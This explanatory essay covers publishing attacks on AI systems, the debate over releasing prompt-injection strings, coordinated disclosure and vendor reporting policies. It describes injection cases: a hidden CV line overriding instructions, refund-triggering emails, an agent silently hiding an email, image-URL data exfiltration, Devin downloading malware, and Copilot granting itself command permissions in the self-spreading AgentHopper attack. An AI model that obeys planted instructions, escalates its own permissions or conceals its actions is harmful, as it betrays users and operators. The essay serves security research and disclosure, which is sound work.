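# Publishing Real Attacks on AI Systems: Disclosure, Redaction and Credit

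## What a record of an attack contains and whom it can harm

Researchers, security firms and the organisers of hacking competitions gather inputs that make AI systems misbehave, and many publish part of what they gather. An attack record describes one such attack, including the input, the system it was used on, the system's response and the surrounding details. An attack collection is a public dataset, repository or database of these records. Defenders use collections to test their own systems, but a stranger could also find in them a working attack, a company's private instructions to its AI system, or a password that still opens an account. Whoever holds the records therefore has to decide what to publish, what to redact and when.

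Several parties have a stake in that decision. The developer makes the model, the operator runs a product built on it, and customers use that product. The finder is the person or team that discovers a flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people report AI failures, defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a safety, security or other policy, whether or not anyone has yet come to harm. It reserves "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation.

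### How an AI product is put together

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text it has received so far. An operator building a product on a model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. The operator may add tools, which are functions the model can call to look something up, send a message or run a command. The operator also feeds in outside data such as emails, web pages or uploaded files. For example, an invented furniture shop, Harbour Lane, has an assistant for returns. The assistant's system prompt sets out the refund rules, its tools find orders and issue refunds, and its outside data are the emails customers send.

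Software joins all of this into one long text and passes it to the model. This causes trouble because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data within that text, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025.

In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the missing boundary by hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its operator or user. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds a hidden line telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the application, and the model follows the line instead of treating it as part of the CV.

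A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety rules forbid. Suppose a developer trains its model not to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics. A user asks for a short play in which a character sings a current hit from start to finish, and the model writes out the lyrics as dialogue. The user is the attacker here, whereas in the CV case the user is the recruiter, who is the victim.

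The term "prompt injection" is also used more loosely in the field. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) applies it to attacks typed straight into the chat, which it calls "direct", as well as to "indirect" attacks, which arrive through outside data, as in the CV. The paper covers a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan AI, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work under stated conditions, was 27.1% for indirect attacks and 5.7% for direct ones.

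### The fields of a record

Suppose a finder emails Harbour Lane's assistant and gets it to issue refunds it should refuse. The record might look like this.

| Field | Invented entry | Whom publication could harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack string (the exact text that causes the misbehaviour) | A paragraph in white type at the foot of an email, asking for refunds on every order | Other operators with the same weakness; Harbour Lane, until it blocks the attack; the developer |
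| System prompt | Two pages of refund rules, with the sum above which a manager must approve | Harbour Lane |
| Tool definitions | Names and inputs of the order and refund functions | Harbour Lane |
| Transcript | The whole exchange, with a customer's order history and home address | Customers |
| Keys | A live key for the payment service, which one tool printed in an error message | Harbour Lane and its customers |
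| Addresses | The assistant's web address; the finder's email address | Harbour Lane; the finder |
| Dates | Day and hour of the test, with the model version | Harbour Lane; the finder |
| Finder's name | A freelance researcher | The finder |

The attack string is the most useful part of the record to publish, but it can also harm the people furthest removed from the original attack. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a study of injections planted in web pages, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) published the strings they found because developers could not test or repair their systems without them. They knew that some of the strings tried to extract system prompts or access keys.

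System prompts and tool definitions can also help an attacker. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition in which the organisers showed attackers the preceding conversation and the exact tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a real attacker would need separate reconnaissance to learn such things as the names of tools. A published record that lists them removes that need. According to David C, the worst outcome of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, so a reader can also use the list to judge whether Harbour Lane is worth attacking.

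Printing only the assistant's final reply, without the rest of the transcript, would often remove the evidence of an attack. Dziemian and colleagues required attacks to stay hidden. In one of their scenarios, a user asks for urgent emails, and the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of its summary and reports nothing odd. The attack is visible only in the log of tool calls, and tool calls also tend to contain customers' data. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* illustrates its method with an assistant that discloses another patient's medical records. That patient was fictional, but printing such a record from a working clinic would repeat the leak.

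A live key is the simplest case, because anyone who reads it can use it until the operator revokes it. An address can harm the site it identifies. Khodayari and colleagues feared that web addresses and domain names would bring the sites in their data unwanted traffic and embarrassment, so they removed both from the public version and offer the full data only to researchers they have vetted.

Developers badly want a record to include dates and versions. They told Longpre and colleagues that a repair depends on knowing the model, its version, the channel through which the reporter reached it and the reporter's location. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several families, versions and modes, and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Each of these details also helps a reader work out which organisation the record describes.

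How much of this a record contains depends partly on the form the finder filled in. Among the twelve reporting systems in the survey, forms ranged from 7 fields, for the one OpenAI hosts with the bug-bounty firm Bugcrowd, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI. Only three of the twelve systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Finders who are named can get credit for their work, but an annoyed company can also identify them and threaten legal action.

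### Where the public can find records

Competitions produce the largest collections of attacks. The Gray Swan contest of March and April 2025 drew about 1.8 million attempts from almost 2,000 people against 22 models, and over 62,000 succeeded. A later contest drew 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. *AI Red-Team & Prompt Engineering Resource Guide*, a Gray Swan directory by Croft, also lists the HackAPrompt dataset, which has more than 600,000 submissions from another contest.

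A benchmark suite is a smaller selection of attacks that lets people compare models on the same attacks. Gray Swan kept 4,700 attacks from the 2025 contest, covering 44 simulated deployments. It planned to keep the ranking private so that developers could not train their models on the attacks and attackers could not copy them. For the later contest, it selected 2,679 attacks and published the test environments. The only attack strings it released were 95 attacks on the open model Qwen that had failed against every closed model.

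Incident databases collect accounts of events. The AI Incident Database compiles cases from the news, while the AI Vulnerability Database takes submissions from users. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques and illustrates them with case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies in the latest phase of work and a move to monthly releases. A reader can learn a technique from such an account without seeing the string used in the attack.

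Vendor disclosure feeds are notices about flaws in named products, issued by the software maker or by an intermediary between the maker and the person who found the flaw. These feeds contain little about AI models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

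Enthusiasts also keep repositories, much less formally. Croft's directory links to a jailbreak collection that more than 10,000 users have starred, and to a collection of system prompts leaked from real products. The people who wrote those prompts presumably had no say in whether they were published.

### Live systems and test environments

A record from a test environment starts with a scripted scenario. Each scenario in the later Gray Swan contest specified an ordinary user task, a marked spot for the injection, a harmful action to aim for and the criteria for success. A program then checked whether the model had taken the action, and in most scenarios a second judge scored whether the model's visible reply revealed the attack. The victims are fictional, and an attack recorded as successful is certain to have worked, at least in that run.

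Records of attacks in simulated settings can still contain text written by real people. To make the coding scenarios realistic, the organisers copied existing open-source projects and adapted the opening conversations from real transcripts of coding tools.

The web records of Khodayari and colleagues are nearly the reverse, because they come from real sites but contain no sign that the attack ever worked on anyone. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of injections, also using two further search services, and confirmed 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts. For each candidate they stored the matching phrase, 1,000 characters of text around it, its place in the page or its headers, and the kind of page element that carried it, so the record includes some of the site's own text. To estimate how often the attacks work, they ran 5,200 offline trials on 13 models. Compliance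 peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

A record from a deployed product can involve real victims and an attack proven to work, which makes it the most useful kind of record and the most dangerous to publish. More of these records are likely to appear. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public contest, sponsored by several developers, that pays for injections against production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model in a finished product.

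### How coordinated disclosure arose

People in software security have argued about publication for decades. Mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which began in 1993, let people post full details of a flaw to everyone at once, on the reasoning that defenders need the facts to protect themselves. In June 2000 a hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, which the University of Fribourg describes as the first attempt to formalise disclosure to vendors, the companies that make or maintain the product. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, version 2.0 gave a vendor five working days to reply to the person who found a flaw. That version left the finder free to decide what to eventually publish, including attack tools.

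Two years later, Christey and Wysopal (2002) submitted a fuller procedure, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, to the body that sets internet standards. They wrote that disclosure had been "a divisive topic for years". Their draft set 30 days between the first notice and release. It also allowed a finder to publish if the vendor did not respond well enough, as Christey (2002) told Bugtraq readers that August in *Re: it's all about timing*.

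Coordinated disclosure, which grew out of these efforts, means privately telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the steps. A finder discovers a flaw and reports it to the vendor. The vendor checks the report, ranks it against others and prepares a remedy, usually a patch. The parties then tell the public, and the organisations that run the software (deployers) install the patch. A coordinator may join if many vendors are involved or the parties disagree. The remedy comes before the public warning because a warning without one can give attackers the advantage until the flaw is fixed.

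These roles apply only roughly to AI. The developer resembles the vendor and the operator resembles the deployer, but Harbour Lane wrote its own system prompt and connected its own refund tool, so it may be responsible for the repair. Khodayari and colleagues assign ultimate responsibility to whoever builds the agent, because the builder chooses the model, the tools and the form in which the agent receives web pages.

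Deciding whom to tell is harder too, because one attack may work on many developers' models. Dziemian and colleagues reran their selected attacks on 15 models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. One family of near-identical attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The rates may be somewhat inflated, since contestants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, and 44 is a small sample. Software products have also shared flaws. In the same message, Christey cited one in zlib, a compression component that many products included. But a vendor can look up whether its product contains zlib, while an AI developer has no parts list to check for weaknesses its model shares with a rival's. Recipients also do not pass reports on by default,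 so the finder has to write to each developer separately.

The other difficulty is that prompt injection may have no complete fix. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, by sending the command and the data separately so that the database never executes the data. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix, because a model processes commands and data as one stream of tokens. Operators can reduce the risk, but not eliminate it, by filtering inputs, marking outside text as data and limiting what the tools may do. Even a single attack can't be clearly classed as fixed or not fixed, since many of the winning attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model.

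Improvement therefore means that attacks succeed less often. The same selected attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. A finder who waits for the patch before publishing may wait indefinitely, and security researchers disagree about whether a private report still makes sense in that case.

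## The dispute over publishing attack strings

Someone who reports an attack string privately usually expects the vendor to fix something. Michael Bargury, a security researcher, argued in April 2025 that prompt injection has no fix, so researchers should share successful attacks publicly. Disesdi Cox, who studies attacks on machine learning, started from the same premise in November 2025 and concluded that publishing the strings makes everyone less safe. They disagree about how useful a string is to attackers and defenders.

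### Private reports and false comfort

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Bargury says that private reports tend to leave customers feeling safer than they are. The vendor blocks the reported string and declares the flaw fixed, but another string works, often on the same day. He regards the underlying risk as a design choice by vendors, who decide how much power to give their agents. Whoever takes control of an agent can do anything it can do for its user, so more powerful agents are more dangerous, and customers bear that risk. He doubts that customers can judge the risk, or that vendors will hold back risky features, unless people see working demonstrations.

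Customers can stay uninformed even when vendors take reports seriously. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, the three companies paid people who found flaws in their agents, then kept quiet about the flaws.

Bargury wants the field to treat attack strings like malware. A computer that can run any program can run a malicious one, and nobody expects Microsoft or Apple to fix that. An analyst who finds new malware therefore shares it with other defenders as soon as possible instead of reporting it privately to those companies and waiting. Everyone understands that blocking one variant doesn't stop the others. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, has also compared prompt injection with the computer viruses of the early 2000s, a comparison Bargury welcomed in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).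 Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) goes further and classifies these attacks as a kind of malware, "promptware", which gains access to a system, spreads and then carries out its objective.

Taken literally, the malware analogy supports publishing less than the full attack string. Bargury himself adds that analysts actually share the malware's hash, a short code calculated from the file. A defender can use the hash to recognise an exact copy, but nobody can rebuild the malware from it. A hash of an attack string would be similarly safe to publish but almost useless, because changing a single comma changes the hash. Bargury predicts that giant lists of bad prompts will fail, as he thinks antivirus software did, so on his view publishing the string itself wouldn't help a filter much either. That leaves demonstration as the main reason to publish a string, and a few well-chosen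 examples might serve that purpose as well as a complete library.

He would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which vendors can make unknowingly and then correct. In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker (2025), a bug bounty hunter, explains how to tell such mistakes apart from the injection itself. Thacker estimates that in about 95% of cases the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after an injection succeeds. One of his examples is an email assistant that automatically loads images from any web address. An injection can make the assistant put private text into an image's address, and the user's browser then sends that text to the attacker when it fetches the image. The vendor can prevent this, whatever the injection's wording, by loading images only from trusted sites or by asking the user first.

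The 95% figure is Thacker's impression from his own work, and he admits that the remaining cases are hard. For example, an assistant might read security logs and decide which events deserve an alert. An attacker who can write text into the logs may get it to ignore a real break-in. The operator can't fix this by removing a tool, because the harm comes from the assistant's judgement, and having a person check every event would defeat the assistant's purpose. Bargury's division between prompts and architecture is little help to a finder here, because the string may be most of what there is to report.

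### The Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, spent August 2025 publishing attacks on AI agents, mainly coding agents, which read, write and run software for a developer. He announced the series on his blog, Embrace the Red, in *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025). His closing list, *Wrap Up*, contains 29 posts on products including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Windsurf, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer. Many of the posts show how an injection could steal data or run an attacker's commands on the developer's machine.

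Rehberger had first reported the flaws in every coding agent he reviewed to the agent's vendor. Some vendors fixed them within days, others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped answering. His later conference paper, *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), reports over two dozen previously unknown flaws, some of which received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, was among the products whose vendors did not respond. In *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger showed that instructions planted on a web page could lead Devin to download and run malware. He reported this on 6 April 2025, and Cognition acknowledged the report within days. It then left his questions about a fix and a joint publication date unanswered for more than 120 days, so he published the attack steps along with his recommendations. He said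 this would let users protect themselves, for instance by keeping secrets and important infrastructure out of Devin's reach. Users could follow his advice without waiting for a patch, but attackers could also read the post.

Cognition was not the only vendor to leave a flaw unfixed. The programmer Simon Willison reviewed the first half of the series in *The Summer of Johann* (2025) and found an "alarming number" of cases in which a vendor had not fixed the flaw within 90 or 120 days. He thought that fixing most of these flaws would have made the products much less useful. This fits Bargury's view that the risk is a design choice, but Rehberger still gave each vendor a chance to respond before he published.

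For the last post, *AgentHopper*, Rehberger built an attack that could spread by itself. A compromised agent would plant the injection in its user's code, and another developer's agent would pick it up from that code. The demonstration relied on flaws in GitHub Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. He described it publicly after the vendors had patched all four, and he had built in a switch that required his approval before the attack touched each codebase.

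The AgentHopper flaws were mostly architectural. Copilot, for example, could edit its own settings and so give itself permission to run commands without asking the user. A vendor can fix that with an ordinary software update, after which the published attack no longer works in the same way. The series therefore best supports publication where a fix exists or where users can act on the warning themselves. It is less relevant to a library of strings that exploit only a model's tendency to follow them.

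Rehberger also publishes to recruit other testers and to pressure vendors. In Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*, he says he makes his research freely available because more people need to test AI systems. The project's website, *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), adds that exposing unresponsive vendors should encourage them to act.

### Cox's case for secrecy

In her post *AI Red Teaming Has An OPSEC Problem*, Cox addressed red teams, the specialists companies hire to test their systems by attacking them. OPSEC, or operational security, means keeping opponents from learning details they could use. Daniel Miessler's *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (2025) quotes the main steps of her argument before answering them.

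According to the passages he quotes, nobody can patch these attacks, and an operator who hardens a system against one prompt, or even 50,000, still leaves a nearly infinite number of variants. An attacker can take a published prompt, even one the system already blocks, and alter it until a version gets through. As Cox puts it, "You pick one prompt, and iterate." Publication gives the attacker that first prompt without giving the operator a fix.

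Cox thinks the danger is greatest for a red team's own clients. In a hypothetical case, a security firm tests Harbour Lane's assistant with a library of prompts that anyone can download, and Harbour Lane adjusts the assistant until it withstands all of them. An attacker who learns which firm ran the tests then has a good idea of the wording Harbour Lane has prepared for, and can start with slight variations on it. Cox therefore says that a firm that maintains a public library of its test prompts endangers every client it has ever had.

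Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, discuss small changes to an input, such as a picture, that make a model misclassify it. They cite earlier findings that successful changes form large connected regions rather than scattered points, and that such a region may extend in about 25 independent directions. Two models' regions are more likely to overlap when they extend in more directions, which helps explain why an attack built on one model often works on another. Cox and Bunzel conclude that no tester can cover every such region. They propose building attacks on several stand-in models, some similar to the target and some very different, to cover as much as possible.

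If prompts behave in the same way, a published string lies inside one of these regions, and many nearby strings will also work. This would support Cox's warning about variants. But the paper's proposed thresholds come from image classifiers, and it does not discuss publication. Words cannot change by tiny amounts as pixel brightness can, so applying the geometry to text requires further evidence.

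Easy transfer also weakens the case for secrecy, because an attacker who can build attacks on a stand-in model needs no published string. In *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution*, Cox (2026) says that anyone with enough computing power could use her testing method against other people's systems with only public information, and that someone probably already has. She describes the method in that post, openly calls it an adversarial tool, and writes that she published it because the heads of AI security companies had ignored her private warnings for more than a year. Rehberger had published the Devin attack after a similar silence. Cox evidently accepts publishing methods in some circumstances, and in November she objected to publishing the prompts themselves.

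### Zero-days and Metasploit

Miessler, who also works in AI security, restates Cox's case as strongly as he can by comparing an attack string to a zero-day exploit, which takes advantage of a flaw that has no fix yet, often because the vendor doesn't know about it. Security researchers broadly agree that nobody should publish a zero-day exploit immediately. An attack string seems to call for at least as much care, since there may never be a complete fix and attackers can move faster than defenders.

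But no patch is coming, so anyone who follows the comparison must either keep the string secret indefinitely or publish it while it still works. Bargury rejects the phrase "zero-day prompt" for a different reason. He says researchers now generate such prompts automatically and always have some that work, so no single prompt is as valuable as a rare exploit.

Miessler thinks a prompt library has more in common with Metasploit, a free toolkit of ready-made exploits. Critics said Metasploit would help attackers too, and he asks Cox to explain why prompts should be different. He argues that defenders need to know how attacks work in practice. He also says that capable attackers have long known how to combine and vary strings automatically, and that he and many others can now get an AI model to build a tool for this with a single request. If so, serious attackers would learn very little from a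 public library.

Supporters of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with an archive of jailbreaks, make a similar argument. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends the archive by pointing out that the code for most jailbreaking attacks is already public, so malicious users can produce the strings themselves. It adds that developers can train models on the strings to make them more robust. The archive's creators also shared it with leading AI companies before making it public.

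The history of attack tools only partly supports Miessler. Patrick Fussell, who leads the teams at IBM that simulate attacks on clients, recounts some of it in *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*. Public tools helped newcomers learn the trade and showed defenders what they were facing. But ransomware operations have also used common frameworks for controlling hacked machines, and state-backed intruders adopted the hacking tool Mimikatz almost as soon as it appeared.

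A prompt library is also a less reliable test than a set of software exploits. Running a Metasploit exploit against a server can show an operator whether a particular flaw is still there to be patched. When the prompts in a library fail, the operator learns little about whether the next variant will fail too. The comparison is therefore more convincing about what attackers already know than about what defenders gain.

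### When published techniques become training data

Fussell has generally favoured sharing among professionals, provided that they think about how widely they publish and who will read it. He now expects that balance to change because AI models learn from public text. A blog post, code repository or recorded talk about a new technique can end up in training data. Six years ago, he writes, a novice who read about a technique still had to set up a practice system, work through failures and build skill, which gave defenders time to prepare. Today a novice can ask a model to do much of that work.

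His argument is broader than Cox's because it applies to explanations as well as exact strings. He expects researchers to keep teaching the basics in public while moving their newest techniques into invitation-only groups. Some conference speakers already describe a technique without releasing all the code, and some toolmakers provide their tools only to users they know. He acknowledges that newcomers will find it harder to learn, and that vendors' security teams will lose public research they rely on to detect attacks.

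Fussell sees a benefit in professional techniques staying effective for longer. This helps red teams, but the result is mixed for everyone else, because a technique stays effective when defenders haven't learned to stop it, and a criminal who finds it independently also benefits. He argues that defenders inside trusted groups will get earlier and more detailed information, but an operator such as Harbour Lane would probably not be in one. His account is a forecast based on experience, and he does not measure how much models have learned from published attacks.

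Public prompts can cause a separate problem when they enter training data. In *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, Libert and Henselmans (2026) studied prompts that testers use to check whether a model refuses harmful requests. They report that widely circulated prompts can create narrow blind spots, where a model fails more often on those prompts. The prompts then give testers a misleading picture of the model's general behavior. This needn't contradict the claim that developers can usefully train models on jailbreaks. A developer can teach the model to refuse a string during safety training, whereas a web crawler collects the string with whatever surrounds it.

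### Publishing results instead of strings

If the strings stay private, the public still needs a way to judge claims that a product is safe or unsafe. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, from the research organisation TAIRC, proposes that testers publish the system and version they tested, the kinds of attack they tried, their scoring method, the kinds of failure they found and the risk that remained after repairs. They would also report how well the system did its ordinary work, because an assistant that rejects every document could be safe but useless. The exact strings, full transcripts and internal instructions would go only to people responsible for checking or repairing the system.

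The article's main reason is that a fixed set of strings is a poor measure of safety. It cites a 2025 experiment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards body NIST. The centre developed new attacks against an AI agent on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks it had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. A tester who had used only the existing attacks would have badly overestimated the agent's safety. The figures come from one agent in one test environment, but they illustrate why passing a public test is weak evidence that an agent can withstand a determined attacker.

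The article also recommends recording how far each attack got. In one test, Harbour Lane's assistant might only write that it will issue a refund. In another, it might call the refund function, but the payment system rejects the request. In the worst case, the money leaves the account. A simple attack success rate could count all three as successes, but only the last shows that every control failed. An operator who read about that last case would learn that the refund function needs an independent check, and could add one without seeing the attack string.

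Some researchers already withhold attack details when they publish. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of injections that activate only when a trigger appears, reports aggregate success rates and prints no working attack on a named product. Its dataset and system-specific details stay private until the affected vendors have had time to fix the problems.

A company could use the secrecy to hide bad results, so the TAIRC article sets out what a tester must disclose in exchange for withholding the strings. The public report must include any serious failure, identify the affected version or type of system, and state whether the attack completed an action and whether anyone has fixed the flaw. Independent reviewers should also be able to inspect the full evidence. The proposal depends heavily on those reviewers, because ordinary readers who see only the public report must trust that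 someone has checked it.

### What both sides already keep private

Miessler accepts part of Cox's argument in practice. He says that he and his friends who test clients' AI systems may describe a technique or a new class of attack, but are careful never to publish the specific prompts that worked on a client. He can vouch only for people he knows, and he says there "at least" should be a difference between public prompts and client prompts, which allows that other firms may be less careful.

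This still doesn't fully answer Cox, because she objects to publishing the prompts that testers use, including those that failed. If a firm attacks Harbour Lane with its public library and one prompt works, the firm can keep the result secret, but the prompt is already public. However, Harbour Lane may have learned of the weakness before a criminal did because the prompt was public. The firm could avoid the problem by writing new prompts for each client and keeping them private, which seems compatible with both Miessler's practice and Cox's warning.

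There is also fairly broad agreement about faults in an application's design. Bargury and Thacker want finders to report them to the vendor, Rehberger reports them and then publishes, and the TAIRC article supports describing the kind of failure publicly. People still disagree about publishing strings that work on a model or a widely sold product, where there is no single client to protect and there may be no fix.

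### Where the two sides part

Miessler argues that partial defences are worth having because no security is perfect, and defences that work 50 to 90% of the time would still reduce the risk significantly. He gives no measurements to support those figures. The value of a partial defence depends on how many times an attacker can try. Suppose Harbour Lane's filter stops 90% of attack emails, and each email's chance of getting through is independent of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 10% with one email, about 65% with ten different emails and over 99% with fifty. The filter would stop most attackers who try once and move on, but would do little to stop a persistent one unless Harbour Lane noticed the failed attempts and blocked the sender.

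Bargury and Cox both write with persistent attackers in mind, and Bargury dismisses blocking one more prompt as public relations. But he supports partial defences that don't depend on recognising an attack. He praises a mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser that lets the agent work without access to the user's accounts, and he wants firm limits on what an agent can do without a person's approval. An operator can impose such limits after reading a description of the flaw. Attack strings are more useful to people who build or train filters, so the case for publishing the strings is stronger when defenders rely more on filters.

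Miessler also worries that people who call the risk inherent will stop looking for ways to remove it. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025), he compares an AI application to the Pope, who has to stand close to crowds. That closeness is a vulnerability even if the Pope accepts it, and treating it as one encourages his protectors to consider alternatives such as a body double. Similarly, AI developers might find a way to separate instructions from data if they keep treating the confusion between them as a flaw. Bargury would probably reply that customers need to know about the risk in the meantime.

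People also disagree about how much a published string helps an attacker. Miessler's claim that attackers already know how to do this is most persuasive for skilled attackers, but Fussell is worried about beginners. A beginner can copy a published string without understanding it. Capable AI models may soon let beginners generate their own strings, though, and Miessler thinks this is extremely close. If he is right, the help that Fussell fears from AI models would make published strings less important to attackers.

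Two recent jailbreak papers took different approaches to disclosure in similar circumstances. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) describes its method, arguing that hiding it would achieve little because anyone who can write a prompt can carry out the attack. Its researchers told OpenAI before publishing and removed the harmful content from the printed templates. *ADVERSA* (2026) relies on well-known strategies, so its author notified no vendor before publication. The author still withheld the exact prompts, judging that even when a strategy is public, its precise wording could help attackers without offering researchers a comparable benefit.

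Cox, Bargury and Miessler all believe that attackers can easily produce variants, but they have different starting points in mind. A published string saves very little effort if an attacker can easily generate a working one from scratch, but it could save most of the effort if variants are easy to produce only once the attacker has a string that works. The TAIRC article cites a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues adapted their attacks to eight defences and got past all of them, with success rates above 50%. That study and the NIST experiment show that skilled researchers can produce variants, but neither compares attackers who began with a published string with attackers who had none.

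The family of near-identical attacks that Dziemian and colleagues found is somewhat closer to what Cox describes. Small changes to a proven string were clearly very effective in that competition, but the results don't show how hard it was to find the first string.

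## Reporting privately first, then releasing details in stages

The usual compromise between posting an attack string at once and keeping it secret forever is to report it privately, wait, and then use staged release. Staged release means publishing a summary for everyone while giving the full details only to vetted users, or only later. The finder who got refunds out of Harbour Lane's assistant would first send the complete record to the shop and to the developer of its model. After an agreed wait, the finder would publish a short account of how hidden text in an email triggered refunds, and advise other shops to add an independent check to their refund functions. Researchers could ask for the email itself, which might or might not be made public later.

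This would warn operators, as Bargury wants, without giving strangers the first working prompt, which is what worries Cox. But the compromise depends on the finder reaching someone who will act, and on whoever holds the full record sharing it sensibly.

### Three proposals for reporting AI flaws

For the private stage, *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone a flaw affects. Its contributors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the bounty platform HackerOne.

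In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel list what the standard report should contain: the affected system, the time of the test, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates, and tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in a model's output, the finder should also measure how often the bad output appears. A developer who tried the refund email once and saw it fail might close the report, but would know to try again if the finder had noted that it worked in 12 of 40 attempts.

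Companies that include AI in their bug bounties often accept only security flaws. Longpre and Appel want them to accept safety and trustworthiness flaws too, to publish rules for testers, and to promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows them in good faith (a "safe harbour"). They also want testers to be able to report anonymously and still talk to the developer while it reproduces the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which isn't designed for anonymous two-way communication.

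One proposal for flaws that affect many developers is an AI Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send each report to everyone who might need to act, from suppliers of training data to companies that build apps on a model, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the centre would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. Such coordination is most useful when one attack works on several models, because publishing once the first developer has fixed its model would expose the others.

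*Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) is much more pessimistic, arguing that adapting existing reporting processes to AI security is "doomed to fail", partly because nobody has settled how to treat intellectual property or who owns a vulnerability. Ownership is a problem in the Harbour Lane case because the developer could blame the shop for connecting a refund tool with no check on it, and the shop could blame the model for following instructions in an email. A coordination centre could ensure that both received the report, but it couldn't make either accept responsibility.

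### What AI vendors accept

Many vendors have no channel for receiving reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that the market analyst Gartner lists in nine AI-related product categories. They looked for each company's reporting policy in security.txt (a file in which websites give their security contacts), on the main bounty platforms, and through web searches. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. About 40% paid bounties, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The remaining 21 companies offered little more than a contact address.

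Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. A vendor that doesn't mention them may still handle an AI system that leaks customer data as it would any other leak, but the finder can't be sure. Companies that make models did better than the rest, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a reporting channel. Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel.

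Vendors' willingness to accept a report depended heavily on the kind of flaw. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data through an AI system accepted reports of it. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of the 14 policies that mentioned it, jailbreaks in 3 of 11, and hallucinations, where a model states falsehoods as fact, in 1 of 7. These counts are small because most policies don't discuss such flaws. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents involving the same vendors. Most of those incidents concerned harmful content, and vendors are less consistent about accepting reports of it.

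Vendors gave various reasons for excluding AI flaws. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that it may not be feasible to prevent jailbreaks completely. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven considered the behaviour expected, and five objected that the flaw couldn't be reliably reproduced. These are sensible reasons not to pay for a jailbreak as if it were an ordinary bug, but weaker reasons to refuse a report of one, because a finder with no private channel may well post the jailbreak on social media.

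Some companies accept reports that they won't pay for. OpenAI asks finders to send jailbreaks to a feedback form instead of its main bounty programme because, OpenAI says, they aren't discrete bugs it can fix directly. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* describes OpenAI's separate Safety Bug Bounty, which accepts prompt injections that hijack an OpenAI agent and make it take harmful actions or expose a user's information. This programme also excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and invites researchers to apply.

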